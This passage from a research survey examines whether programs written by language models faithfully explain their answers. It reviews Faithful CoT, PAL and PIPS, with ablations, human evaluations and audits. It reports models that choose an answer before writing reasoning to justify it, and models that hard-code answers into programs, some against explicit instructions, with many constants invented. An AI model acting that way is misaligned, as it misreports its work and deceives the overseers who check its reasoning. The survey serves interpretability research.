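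*The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) gives a counterexample. The selector uses an ordinary classifier to judge whether a whole review is positive. It then picks the review's first word if the judgement is positive, and the first two words if it is negative. The second network can match the ordinary classifier's accuracy just by counting these words. Its label depends entirely on the rationale, but the rationale doesn't explain why the review was judged positive or negative.

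The selector could also use the same trick by picking, instead of the opening words, the three most positive words after a positive judgement and the three most negative after a negative one. Readers would probably find this rationale convincing, although the judgement still came first. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a rationale is only as interpretable as the selector that chose it. They compare the rationale to the internal summary that an image classifier computes just before its last step. That step uses only the summary, yet researchers rarely treat the summary as an explanation, because a black box produces it.

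In program-based reasoning, the language model is the selector, the program is the rationale, and the interpreter replaces the second network. The constant program openly passes on a finished answer. A halving program written after the model had already reached 72 would do the same, but it would look more like the source of the answer.

#### What a fixed interpreter rules out

The comparison is imperfect, because two networks trained together can develop a private code. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that identified handwritten digits with 96% accuracy when one network, the selector, passed only a single pixel to the other. One pixel does not contain enough of the image to identify a digit. The selector had classified the digit itself and signalled the answer through its choice of pixel.

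Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, show that such associations arise easily, even when the original data contain no misleading patterns. In one hand-picked case, the rationale for a positive judgement of a beer's appearance was a single full stop. The selector had tended to pick full stops from positive reviews, and the second network had learned to treat them as a sign of a positive review.

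A Python interpreter does not learn, so it cannot develop a private code with the model that writes the program, as two trained networks could. It runs `answer = 72` according to Python's published rules, which anyone can check. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) identifies two problems, and using an interpreter removes only the first. The first is the "Trojan explanation", which carries information in a form that its readers do not expect, such as the position of a pixel. The second is the "dominant selector", which reaches a decision on one basis and then passes on other material that will lead to the same decision.

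Their example is an imaginary film review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." The selector classes the review as negative because it has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, but it passes only the word "disappointed" to the second network, which then labels the review as negative for what looks like a sensible reason. An interpreter doesn't prevent this problem, because a model could choose an answer based on a professor's hint and then write reasonable-looking code that leads to it.

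Jethani and colleagues also prove that when training rewards short explanations, the preferred solution leaves out information that matters only for choosing which other inputs to use. For example, if a patient with chest pain has an abnormal level of troponin, a marker of heart injury, doctors should look at heart imaging to judge the risk of death, while a normal level may make a chest X-ray more useful. A selector can read the troponin level and pass on only the relevant image, so the explanation omits troponin even though it mattered for every patient.

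The proof concerns networks trained together and does not apply to language models, but programs can have the same gap. If a detail in a question leads the model to choose one formula over another, the program contains the chosen formula but may not contain the detail or show that the model made a choice.

#### Earlier designs with the same gap

*Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020) introduced FRESH, a text classifier with three parts. The first is a network that learns to label whole texts, and its internal scores indicate which words mattered. An extractor then keeps the highest-scoring words, and a separate classifier learns to label the texts from those words alone. This last classifier can use only the extracted words, but the network that helped choose them had already learned to predict the label from the full text.

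Training the parts separately seems to help. Jacovi and Goldberg tried to predict such systems' decisions from only the positions of the selected words. On news articles with four possible topics, they succeeded 35.4% of the time for FRESH, compared with 41.4% for an older system whose parts were trained together. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. They caution that this shows only that the design allowed the classifiers to use the positions, not that they did.

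Other systems replaced the selected words with free-text explanations. One model writes the explanation, and a second model reads it and gives the answer. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) describes this design as faithful by construction, with caveats, including that the first model must implicitly predict the answer before it can write an explanation.

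An explanation may also leave out information the second model needs. For example, one question asks what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends, and the explanation is that this usually indicates a good time. The second model has to choose between "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion" without the question. On one set of commonsense questions, giving the second model the question raised its accuracy from 68.6% to 80.8%, even though people had written the explanations. By contrast, a solver running a program can produce an answer only from the code and its own fixed rules.

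Kumar and Talukdar (2020) also argue in *NILE* that a model must infer the answer before explaining it. Their task is to decide whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. Explanations for the three labels tend to follow different templates, so a second model can recognise the label from the template and ignore the content. NILE therefore writes an explanation for each label, and the second model chooses a label using the explanations and the original sentences.

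To test whether the second model used the content of the explanations, they replaced each one with a random explanation written for the same label but for different sentences. Accuracy in an early version fell only from 91.6% to 88.1%, so the content had made little difference. After they trained the system on deliberately mismatched explanations, the same swap cut accuracy from 91.3% to 35.3%, close to chance. A more common test, which gives the model only the explanations, would have favoured the wrong version, because the early system scored 69.4% on it and the corrected one 46.1%.

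An interpreter needs no such correction because it always follows the code. Program-based reasoning therefore solves a problem in the second half of these pipelines, where the program runs. It doesn't resolve the argument about the first half, because a language model may still infer the answer before it writes the program.

There is evidence that models can settle on an answer before they reason in prose. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that simple probes could detect the final answer in a model's internal activity before the chain began, and that altering the activity in the direction the probes had found made the model change its answer. Programs need their own tests, and *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (2026) describes one approach. If a model reaches an answer in prose before writing a program, this approach compares that answer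 with the program's output, then grades how much of the answer the program carries over.

Critics disagree about the best response. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest letting the model predict first, then selecting words that are enough to produce the same prediction. The words would count as evidence supporting the decision, with no claim that they caused it. Zheng and colleagues prefer that the explanation come first, and they want people to understand how the selector works.

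The second aim, understanding how a selector chooses its rationale, is hard to meet. When Zheng and colleagues replaced single words in film reviews without changing the meaning or the predicted label, the rationale changed 33.5% of the time in one system and 22.6% in another. Graduate students who had seen examples of a selector's choices then tried to match rationales to the original and altered sentences. They got 45 out of 80 right, about what they would have got by guessing. The equivalent aim for programs would be to understand how the language model came to write the code, which the code alone does not show.

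### When the narrow guarantee fails

The guarantee covers only what the solver executes, and only if the solver's output is the final answer. Many systems include steps that do not meet these conditions.

Comments and variable names are the simplest case. The output does not depend on them, so they can misdescribe the calculation without changing the result. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) gives an extreme example, in which versions of GPT-2, a small and now very old model, were trained to explain code. Their explanations correctly stated how the running time grows only about 18% of the time, while guessing among the three options would give 33%. Current models should do much better, but running the code would still not reveal a wrong explanation.

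The guarantee also fails when a language model simulates the execution, as in parts of Chain of Code. The answer is then no longer E(C), and the model can again go directly from Q to A.

The guarantee is also lost if the program runs normally but a language model rewords the result, as in one of the two versions that Pan and colleagues built. Their other version rewords the result using fixed rules, which preserves the guarantee.

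*Moxia* (2026) describes a mathematics system that also applies this principle to the explanation. Fixed code computes the answer and records each step, and a display layer turns the record into text. The display layer contains no model and has no access to the problem, so it cannot add a step. For one counting problem, the language model supplied only the values n = 7 and k = 3, and the fixed code provided the whole mathematical argument. Of 4,780 correct answers in a test, 4,770 came with a derivation. The system had no derivation for the other ten and showed none.

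Voting weakens the guarantee in a less obvious way. Lyu and colleagues test a version of their method with self-consistency, in which the model writes 40 programs for each question and the most common output becomes the answer:

A = most common value among E(C₁), E(C₂), …, E(C₄₀)

The model's temperature, a setting that controls how much its outputs vary, is 0.4, so the programs can differ. Suppose 22 of them print 72 and 18 print 96. The system answers 72 and can display one of the 22 programs as its explanation. That program outputs 72, but it doesn't explain why 72 won the vote. If three of the 22 had printed 96 instead, the answer would have been 96. The 22 programs could also have nothing in common except their output. For example, some could halve a number while others just print a constant.

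One program therefore no longer determines the answer, and the question can add information because it shaped the other 39. The guarantee still holds for all 40 programs and the voting rule together, but few people would read 40 programs to understand one answer. In effect, the vote estimates the sum of P(C|Q) over the programs that produce each answer and picks the answer with the largest sum, so the choice depends on probabilities that the guarantee doesn't explain.

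Finally, the solver has to be deterministic. If a program draws a random number or checks today's date, the same code can give different answers on different runs. H(A|C) is then above zero, and a full explanation has to include the random number or the date.

### How much the proponents claim

Lyu and colleagues claim faithfulness only for the execution stage and describe translation as "still opaque". In a footnote, they add that they do not claim the process of generating the program is interpretable, and they leave that problem to research on the inner workings of language models. Jain and colleagues similarly claim only that FRESH's rationales are faithful with respect to the final classifier.

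On this reading, the selector objection describes a limit that the method's proponents already acknowledge, rather than refuting the method. However, Lyu and colleagues also make the broader claim that their chains explain "how the model arrives at the answer". This is partly true if "the model" means the whole system, since the program accounts for the solver's part of the process. If it means the language model, the guarantee does not support the claim. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, warns in its introduction to the method that the opaque translation step leaves plenty of room for undetected errors or bad behaviour.

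The narrow guarantee is still useful. Someone who corrects a faulty program and runs it gets an answer that follows from the correction, which is not guaranteed when they correct a prose chain. They can also verify an answer without trusting the model by checking that the program is a sound way to solve the problem. That may be enough for a tax calculation, but it doesn't show whether a hint or a prejudice influenced the model, because the model could have chosen the answer for a different reason and still written a sound program that produces it.

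## What accuracy tests show when parts of the method are removed

Most tests of program-based reasoning measure accuracy, the share of questions a system answers correctly. Accuracy can provide only indirect evidence of whether a program reflects how the model came to write it. If a model rarely gets the right answer without a program, its correct programs are unlikely to be justifications for answers it already had. Researchers have also removed parts of the method one at a time, which shows how each part affects accuracy.

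### The 2023 results

Lyu and colleagues tested Faithful CoT on ten datasets, mainly with Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code. The table gives accuracy in percent with greedy decoding, in which the model always writes the most probable next token. In the "Direct" column, the prompt's examples contained questions and answers but no reasoning.

| Dataset | Task | Direct | Chain-of-thought | Faithful CoT |
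|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade-school arithmetic | 19.6 | 63.3 | 72.3 |
| SVAMP | Arithmetic | 69.5 | 77.3 | 83.4 |
| MultiArith | Arithmetic | 43.8 | 96.5 | 98.8 |
| ASDiv | Arithmetic | 72.1 | 80.0 | 80.2 |
| AQuA | Multiple-choice algebra | 31.5 | 42.1 | 47.2 |
| SayCan | Plans for a household robot | 82.5 | 86.4 | 89.3 |
| StrategyQA | Yes-or-no general knowledge | 63.9 | 72.5 | 63.0 |
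| Date Understanding | Working out dates | 51.3 | 59.9 | 81.6 |
| Sports Understanding | Plausibility of sports sentences | 71.9 | 98.6 | 99.1 |
| CLUTRR | Family relations | 42.0 | 48.5 | 58.9 |

Faithful CoT beat ordinary chain-of-thought on nine of the ten datasets, though the margin was half a point or less on ASDiv and Sports Understanding. The gain on GSM8K did not depend on a particular set of prompt examples, since accuracy stayed between 71.1% and 72.6% across six sets. These results are now mainly of historical interest because OpenAI discontinued the model used in March 2023, and most other researchers cannot repeat the tests.

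The exception was StrategyQA, which has questions such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" Accuracy fell from 72.5% to 63.0%, slightly below direct answering. To find out why, Lyu and colleagues examined 70 questions that chain-of-thought got right and Faithful CoT got wrong. In 29% of them, Codex made syntax errors in its Datalog code. In another 24%, it kept generating subquestions without stopping. For a question about whether potatoes are native to Europe, the subquestions went from the Andes to South America and eventually to the "Multiverse" and the "Omniverse". In 17%, it wrote irrelevant subquestions.

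Lyu and colleagues think that Codex had seen little Datalog in training, and that having to write it also made the English subquestions worse. They add that many StrategyQA questions are hard because they require facts that a solver cannot supply. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) similarly says that Program of Thoughts clearly helps in mathematics but is probably not the best option for StrategyQA.

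When Gao and colleagues tested Codex on GSM8K, it scored 65.6% with chain-of-thought and 72.0% with PAL, a gain close to that of Faithful CoT. They then replaced one number in each question with a random integer of up to seven digits. Chain-of-thought fell to 23.1%, while PAL still scored 61.2%. In 16 of the 25 cases they checked, the model had written nearly identical reasoning for the small and large numbers, so it mostly failed at the arithmetic. Program of Thoughts scored 89.1% on SVAMP, an arithmetic dataset, which was the best earlier result that Lyu and colleagues could find for a prompt with a few examples.

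### Removing the solver

Lyu and colleagues used four of the datasets to test versions of their method with parts removed. In one version, they removed the solver and added the answer to each example in the prompt, so that Codex wrote a program and then stated the answer itself. The other versions kept the solver but cut some or all of the comments.

| Version | GSM8K | Dates | SayCan | CLUTRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
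| Full method | 72.3 | 81.6 | 89.3 | 58.9 |
| No solver | 21.5 | 57.9 | 90.3 | 40.9 |
| Subquestions without dependencies or support | 75.4 | 83.0 | – | 51.8 |
| One introductory comment only | 73.5 | 80.2 | – | 39.6 |
| No comments | 72.8 | 79.7 | 90.3 | 9.3 |

These figures come from the paper's appendix. Some of the changes quoted in its main text differ from them by up to two points.

Without the solver, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 72.3% to 21.5%, barely above the 19.6% for direct answers. Codex could write a correct program and still be unable to state the program's output. Gao and colleagues got a similar result with PAL, where accuracy dropped from 72.0% to 23.2%. In *SatLM* (2023), the model writes a problem as a set of logical constraints, and removing the solver again reduced accuracy to about the level of direct answering.

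This test is hard because the model has to give the answer immediately after the program, without working through it. *SatLM* also includes an easier version, in which the model solves the constraints step by step in prose. That version beat ordinary chain-of-thought by 7.9% on a set of arithmetic problems and 8.1% on CLUTRR, so writing the problem formally helped somewhat even without a solver.

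A more recent experiment found no such value for Python. Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, compared three ways of solving 40 kinds of algorithmic problem, including sorting and finding shortest paths. Six models averaged 17.2% when they reasoned in prose. They did no measurably better, at 17.4%, when they wrote a Python program and simulated it themselves, but averaged 48.8% when a Python interpreter ran the same programs. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) reports a similar pattern on mathematics and logic. In most settings, models that wrote a formal plan did better when a solver carried it out than when they carried it out in prose.

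SayCan, the household robot task, is the exception. Codex scored 90.3% without the solver, with one more correct answer out of 103 than the full method. Lyu and colleagues suggest that the task is easy because the robot has few possible actions. They also point out that each action in the plan closely matches a step in the written reasoning, whereas an arithmetic answer comes only after all the steps.

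### Removing the comments

Removing every comment barely changed accuracy on GSM8K, from 72.3% to 72.8%, but reduced it on family relations from 58.9% to 9.3%. Restoring a single introductory line, describing a program that would answer a series of subquestions, raised it to 39.6%. Lyu and colleagues suggest that comments help when a notation is rare in the model's training data, and they had invented the notation for family relations.

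The solver skips comments, so the drop on family relations must have come from translation, not execution. Codex wrote worse programs when it did not write comments first. Variable names can have a similar effect. When Gao and colleagues removed the comments and replaced the names with random characters, PAL did worse than chain-of-thought on questions about dates and coloured objects.

Comments and names can therefore be part of what led the model to write a particular program, even though they don't affect the program's output. A reader who looks only at the code the solver executes may miss text that influenced it. However, a comment can help a model write good code without describing that code accurately.

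### Forcing the comments and code to agree

Lyu and colleagues also tested forcing the code to follow the dependencies listed in the comments. The code had to use the result of every subquestion listed in its comment, and no results from other subquestions. Their rules did not allow circular dependencies.

In the clips program, for example, the comment on the last step lists the figures for April and May as the ones the total depends on. If the line below it were `answer = int(clips_april * 1.5)`, the program would still return 72, but the line would break the last rule by ignoring the figure for May.

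This test used the five sets of mathematics problems, with self-consistency over 40 programs. Together, the rules reduced accuracy on GSM8K from 80.0% to 75.0%. The loss was largest on SVAMP, at 5.9 points, and was only 0.1 points on MultiArith, the easiest set. The ban on circular dependencies barely reduced accuracy by itself, so most of the loss came from requiring the code to match the listed dependencies.

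Some programs that contributed to correct answers must therefore have had comments that misstated how their steps depended on each other. A developer who chose between the two versions by accuracy would pick the one with the less reliable comments. Even the stricter version checks only which variables the code uses, so it would accept a comment that listed the right subquestions but described adding where the code multiplied.

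### Did the model already know the answer?

The direct-answer results suggest that, for most of its correct programs, Codex probably did not start from the right answer and write a program to fit it. Codex answered 19.6% of GSM8K questions correctly without reasoning, and its programs answered 72.3% correctly. Even if the programs were right on every question Codex could answer directly, they were also right on at least 52.7% of all questions where the direct answer was wrong, which is about 73% of the correct programs.

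Lyu and colleagues did not test this inference from the accuracy figures, but the experiment by Tong and colleagues gives it some support. A model simulating its own faulty program can still ignore the code and answer correctly from the question alone. That happened in at most 1.6% of cases, although about 51% of the programs failed when Python ran them. On these problems, the models seldom got a right answer from anything other than the code.

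The inference has serious limits. Accuracy counts only right answers, but a model can also settle on a wrong answer early. If a professor's hint led Codex to choose 96 and then write a program that returned 96, direct-answer accuracy would not show this. A model might also work out the answer while writing the program, even if it could not give the answer immediately. This is less likely for Codex, because in the test without a solver it gave the right answer only 21.5% of the time, even after finishing the program.

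A model that can't work out the answer without running the program still may not have reasoned the way the program suggests. It could have copied the program's structure from a similar problem in its training data and put in the new numbers.

The inference gets weaker as models improve. GPT-4 answered 46.9% of GSM8K questions correctly when asked directly and 95.0% with Faithful CoT. By the same calculation, the minimum share of correct programs for which the model probably lacked the answer falls from 73% to 51%. On MultiArith, GPT-4 scored 98.7% directly and 98.5% with programs, so the inference fails there. *To CoT or not to CoT?* reports higher direct scores on GSM8K for two 2024 models, 58.8% for GPT-4o and 62.2% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without worked examples in the prompt.

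The argument regains some force on harder questions. On a version of GSM8K with larger numbers, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored only 26.0% and 32.3% when answering directly. As with the planted errors that Jia and Mu studied, the result depends on how hard the question is for the particular model.

Reasoning models further complicate these tests because they can work through a problem in prose before writing any code. Such a model may already have the answer when it begins the program, even if it scores low when made to answer immediately. The relevant figure is its accuracy after reasoning in prose, which is often very high.

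### Whether programs still help stronger models

*FinanceReasoning* (Tang, E and colleagues, 2025) compares chain-of-thought with Program of Thoughts on financial calculations. The table shows accuracy in percent on its 238 hardest problems. All five models except GPT-4o are reasoning models.

| Model | Chain-of-thought | Program of Thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.6 | 83.6 |
| OpenAI o1 | 81.1 | 89.1 |
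| OpenAI o3-mini | 77.3 | 84.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.2 | 85.3 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 63.5 | 61.8 |

Programs still helped most of the reasoning models, but less than they helped GPT-4o. On the easier problems, DeepSeek-R1 did slightly worse with programs. The test favours exact calculation, since an answer had to be within 0.2% of the correct value. On the hard problems, GPT-4o with programs reached about the same accuracy as DeepSeek-R1 reasoning in prose, but used about 54,000 tokens rather than 742,000.

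Tang and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 reason in prose and Claude 3.5 Sonnet turn that reasoning into a program. This scored 87.8%, compared with 85.3% when DeepSeek-R1 wrote the programs itself. In the more accurate setup, DeepSeek-R1 chose the method before the program was written, so the program records the method but not how DeepSeek-R1 chose it.

Tong and colleagues also ran a smaller test with two 2026 models. GPT-5.4 scored 42.6% when it reasoned in prose, 41.4% when it simulated its own code and 54.0% when Python ran the code. The last score leaves out 26 of the 350 questions and would be 50.0% if those counted as wrong. GPT-5.4 therefore still gained from running code, but by much less than the six models in the main test. The scores for Claude Opus 4.6 are not comparable with each other, because the 77.5% for running code covers only 138 of the 350 questions, while the 52.7% for prose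 covers 330.

Code can also compensate for a lack of reasoning training. Zhang, Colas and colleagues (2025) found in *Code-enabled language models can outperform reasoning models on diverse tasks* that ordinary models that alternated between writing prose and running code could match or beat reasoning models built on the same base.

### Why accuracy cannot establish faithfulness

Faithfulness and accuracy can change independently in Lyu and colleagues' results, although they describe "a strong synergy" between the two. On SayCan, removing the solver removed the guarantee that the answer follows from the program, yet accuracy rose slightly. On StrategyQA, Faithful CoT provided that guarantee but scored 9.5 points lower than ordinary chain-of-thought. On family relations, removing the comments from the programs left only 9.3% of answers correct, even though the solver still ran every program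 and each answer still followed from its code. The accuracy gains on arithmetic come mostly from the solver's reliable calculation, which would be just as reliable if the program misrepresented the model's reasons.

Accuracy depends only on the final answers, so on the clips question the constant program scores the same as the halving program, while a program that faithfully records the model's mistake scores zero. Such mistakes could be common, since about 70% of the failures that Tong and colleagues classified were programs that ran normally but returned a wrong answer. Correct answers can also come from bad reasoning, especially on yes-or-no questions, where a faulty program has a good chance of being right by luck. Lyu and colleagues had people check StrategyQA chains that had led to correct answers, and the reviewers judged only about two-thirds of the chains to be fully correct.

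## What inspection of the generated programs shows

The two-thirds figure for StrategyQA comes from a human evaluation by Lyu and colleagues of how often correct answers came from sound reasoning. They sampled 100 of Codex's programs with correct answers for each of four kinds of task. At least three people recruited through the survey site Prolific read each program and its comments, except for the robot plans, and the majority verdict counted. Readers needed experience with Python, except for StrategyQA, where they needed experience with Scala because Prolific could not screen for Datalog. Lyu and colleagues judged the robot plans themselves because Prolific could not screen for the planning language.

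| Task | Fully correct (%) | Fault in the English (%) | Fault in the code (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 92.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Robot plans | 94.0 | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| Family relations | 88.0 | 6.0 | 0.0 |
| Dates | 87.9 | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| Sports | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| StrategyQA | 66.7 | 30.3 | 3.0 |

In the few remaining cases, readers thought the question was flawed or were confused by it. The 100 programs were split among StrategyQA, dates and sports, so the StrategyQA figure comes from only about 33 programs, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 80%. Readers also agreed least on StrategyQA.

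For the StrategyQA question of whether Karachi was part of Alexander the Great's success, the program correctly returned yes, but only by luck. One of its subquestions was which countries are in Pakistan, and the model answered "Pakistan, Afghanistan, and India". The final answer still follows from the code, so the narrow guarantee holds. The false statement might even reflect a false association that influenced the model. Readers who can judge whether an explanation is sound still can't tell whether it matches the process that generated it.

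The readers made mistakes too. Lyu and colleagues rechecked the rejected programs in the three lowest-scoring tasks and found that 8.3% were correct for StrategyQA, 41.7% for dates and 100% for family relations. Some readers of the date programs wrongly thought the code misused a Python library, and others objected that there was a better way to get the answer. The family puzzles are ambiguous, since a child's grandmother may be one's mother or one's mother-in-law. Correcting these errors would leave StrategyQA as the clear outlier. Lyu and colleagues do not report how often the programs that readers accepted were wrong.

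Reading a program is more useful when its answer is wrong. Lyu and colleagues sorted 100 failures on GSM8K and found a wrong subquestion in 49, code that did not answer a correct subquestion in 24, and a misreading of the question's wording in 12. In one misreading, Martin will lose 1.25 pounds a week if he eats Cheerios for breakfast or gain 1.75 pounds a week if he eats donuts, and the question asks how far apart his weight would be after five weeks. Shortened, the program is:

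```python
lost = 1.25 * 5
gained = 1.75 * 5
answer = gained - lost
```

This returns 2.5. The correct answer is 15, because a loss and a gain move his weight in opposite directions, so the two amounts should be added. A reader can find the error in the last line and fix it by changing one sign. The program does not show why the model subtracted. The word "difference" in the question may have prompted it, but the code would look the same if something else had.

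### Programs with the answer written in

Martin's program at least calculates its answer, but Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025) found in *Once Upon an Input* that many programs do not. They gave Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash a Program of Thoughts prompt on 30 sets of questions, most of them from BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a difficult collection. A language model first classified the questions as algorithmic or not, according to whether a computation could solve them. Questions about sorting words and counting objects mostly counted as algorithmic, while those about detecting sarcasm and recommending films did not.

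On the algorithmic tasks, over half of the programs were trivial, with the answer hard-coded as a constant. Stein and colleagues also found syntax errors in 6.3% of programs and the wrong type of output in 11.5%. They attribute the trivial programs to the lack of any specification of how the code should behave. The prompt requires a program that gives the answer, and a program with the answer hard-coded satisfies it.

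One of their examples concerns a picture of coloured shapes. The question is how many large things are in front of the cyan object and behind the brown matte ball. In outline, with the last line inferred from the output, Gemini's program was:

```python
in_front = 0
behind = 0
# In front of the cyan object: blue sphere, yellow cube
# Behind the brown ball: blue sphere
in_front = 2
behind = 1
answer = in_front + behind
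```

The program sets up two counters, but the counting takes place in the comments, and the code contains only the totals. The program returns 3, but the correct answer is 1. According to the comments, only the blue sphere meets both conditions, so they contain enough information to get the right answer. The code can't use that information because it has only the numbers 2 and 1, not the two lists of objects.

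Some systems go further and take answers from comments. *KG2Code* (2026) describes a method that answers questions from a database of facts, normally by running code the model writes. If the code fails, the method takes the answer from the last comment. The paper acknowledges that this gives "weaker faithfulness guarantees", but in those cases there is no guarantee, because the answer did not come from running code.

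Chen, Hao and colleagues (2025) had already reported in *CodeSteer* that GPT-4o often wrote trivial, "text-like" code with hard-coded answers for puzzles that a short search could solve. They added a script that checks the code for signs of real computation, such as loops, searches and permutations, and scores its complexity. A second model uses the score when deciding whether to ask for a better program.

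### Per-Instance Program Synthesis

Stein and colleagues built Per-Instance Program Synthesis (PIPS), a method that writes and improves a new program for each question. It looks for trivial programs and revises them.

PIPS first chooses whether to answer a question in prose or code. Before attempting the question, the model estimates ten probabilities, such as the chance that its first attempt at code would run correctly. A small statistical classifier, trained on a separate set of questions, uses these estimates to make the choice. On questions that Gemini answered correctly with only one of the two approaches, the classifier chose that approach 65.3% of the time.

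If the model chooses code, it extracts the relevant information from the question as structured data. For the picture, this is a list of objects with the colour, material, shape, size and position of each. The model then writes a function that takes the list as input and returns an answer. Ordinary Program of Thoughts programs have no separate input, so any facts they need are mixed in with the code.

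PIPS then runs the function and passes the code, the data and the output to an evaluator, which is another language model call. The evaluator checks whether the code uses the data to compute the answer, whether the output has the right form, and whether the code has bugs or the extracted data has errors. The first model revises the program or the data in response. This repeats until the evaluator finds no problems or the system reaches a limit, set at 30 rounds in the experiments. If no version passes, PIPS uses the last one.

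On algorithmic questions, PIPS reduced the number of trivial programs by as much as 75.6% compared with Program of Thoughts. Syntax errors fell by 86.8% and wrong output types by 49.2%. Stein and colleagues counted well-formed programs using the same criteria that guide the revisions, so the counts show that PIPS is good at satisfying its own check but are weaker evidence about faults the check does not cover.

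Making a model write code for an unsuitable question can worsen its performance. On the mostly non-algorithmic tasks, Gemini did best when it reasoned in ordinary prose and worst with a version of PIPS that always wrote code. A program that labels a remark as sarcastic will usually be trivial because the model has to make the judgement itself. Stein and colleagues recommend skipping the program for such questions, since it adds nothing to the explanation.

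### What the repairs did to accuracy

For the algorithmic tasks in BIG-Bench Extra Hard, Stein and colleagues also measured how much accuracy improved on the questions where PIPS had fixed a particular fault in Gemini's original program.

| Fault repaired | Questions | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax error | 200 | 20.0 |
| Wrong type of output | 297 | 16.8 |
| Unfinished code | 194 | 7.2 |
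| Hard-coded answer | 1,138 | 5.2 |

Hard-coded answers were by far the most common fault, but repairing them helped least. The gain was 5.2 points, or about 59 more correct answers out of 1,138. Repairing a syntax error can only help, because the broken program returns nothing. But a hard-coded answer from the model may already be right, and the repaired program may be wrong. The 5.2 points are a net figure, so the repairs may have corrected many more than 59 answers and made many others wrong.

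Accuracy is therefore a poor way to detect trivial programs, because a system that computed those 1,138 answers would score about the same as one that merely stated them.

Results for individual tasks also support this. The table shows the percentage of questions for which each method produced a non-trivial program, and the accuracy of its answers. The rows are chosen to show how widely the results vary. GPT-4.1-mini and o4-mini are small OpenAI models, and o4-mini is a reasoning model.

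| Task and model | Program of Thoughts: non-trivial | Program of Thoughts: accuracy | PIPS: non-trivial | PIPS: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket matching, o4-mini | 8.8 | 63.7 | 88.8 | 60.6 |
| Bracket matching, GPT-4.1-mini | 6.9 | 17.5 | 95.0 | 50.6 |
| Bracket matching, Gemini-2.0-Flash | 1.9 | 8.1 | 90.0 | 5.0 |
| Time arithmetic, GPT-4.1-mini | 93.1 | 70.6 | 98.8 | 46.3 |
| Family relations, o4-mini | 1.2 | 80.0 | 2.5 | 76.2 |

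On bracket matching, all three models went from writing programs that did almost no real computation to writing programs that did a great deal. Accuracy nearly tripled for GPT-4.1-mini but fell slightly for the other two. On family relations, o4-mini got 80% of the answers right, although almost none of its programs did any real computation. PIPS was as accurate there as ordinary prose, which suggests that it chose prose for nearly every question.

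PIPS raised accuracy overall. On the 17 mostly algorithmic tasks, o4-mini's harmonic mean accuracy rose from 38.9% to 54.8% and Gemini's from 9.4% to 21.7%. A few very low scores can pull a harmonic mean down sharply. But removing trivial programs was only part of the change. Across all 30 tasks, PIPS with Gemini already beat Program of Thoughts by 5.6 points before the evaluator had requested any revisions.

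### What a check on form can miss

The PIPS evaluator rejects code that ignores its input, such as a bare `answer = 72`, but its instructions allow the reasoning itself to be hard-coded, "like a decision tree where the branches are hardcoded". A model could therefore choose an answer first and then write code that uses the input and arrives at that answer.

The new program that PIPS wrote for the picture question shows how little the check establishes. The extracted list gives each object two coordinates, *x* and *y*. The program counts the large objects whose *x* lies between that of the brown ball and that of the cyan object. It finds one, the yellow cube, and returns the correct answer, 1. But *x* normally describes an object's left-right position, and the question is about what is in front and what is behind. The comments in the original program also identified a different object, the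 blue sphere. Stein and colleagues present the new program as a success, and it is one by the standards of accuracy and form, but as an explanation of the answer it is no better than the program about Karachi.

A second example is closer to code written to fit an answer already chosen. The question asks for the colour of a tiny shiny object behind a big ball, which is to the right of a big metallic thing, which is behind a big brown cube. Program of Thoughts had tried to open a nonexistent image file. The PIPS program searches the list of objects and correctly returns "brown". However, it looks for a red cube as the big metallic thing and a sphere as the tiny object, although the question doesn't mention red or give either shape. It also selects the big ball nearest to the red cube, but by the program's own coordinates that ball is to the cube's left, not its right.

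These details suggest, but do not prove, that the model had partly determined which objects the question referred to before it wrote the search. It could instead have taken "red" and "cube" from the list and used them as shortcuts. Either way, the code depends on its input and contains no hard-coded answer, so it passes the check on form.

A model can also do part of the reasoning during extraction, outside the program. Suppose it extracts April's sales as 48 and May's as 24 from the clips question, and the program adds them. The code passes because it uses its input, but the model halved April's figure during extraction, without a solver. PIPS tells the model to include only information present in the question when it revises the data, and the evaluator checks the extracted data for mistakes. Both safeguards depend on a language model following instructions. Stein and colleagues acknowledge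 that extraction "still lacks faithfulness guarantees".

### Audits of 2026 models

More recent models also write programs that don't compute their answers, at rates that vary widely with the task and the prompt. *An Empirical Evaluation of Cost-Efficient Large Language Models on Algorithmic Programming Tasks* (Adikari and Herath, 2026) tested three inexpensive models (Gemini Flash 3, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5) on writing Java code for 992 problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming puzzles that each have a single numerical answer. Although the prompt prohibited putting in known answers, 38.4% of the 7,593 resulting programs did not compute the value they returned.

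Many of these programs contained a plain constant. Of the 1,843 constants that could be compared with a published answer, only 92 matched. The match rate was 44.3% for the first hundred problems, which people have discussed widely online, and 0.1% from problem 401 onwards. The models had probably memorised some of the early answers and invented most of the later ones.

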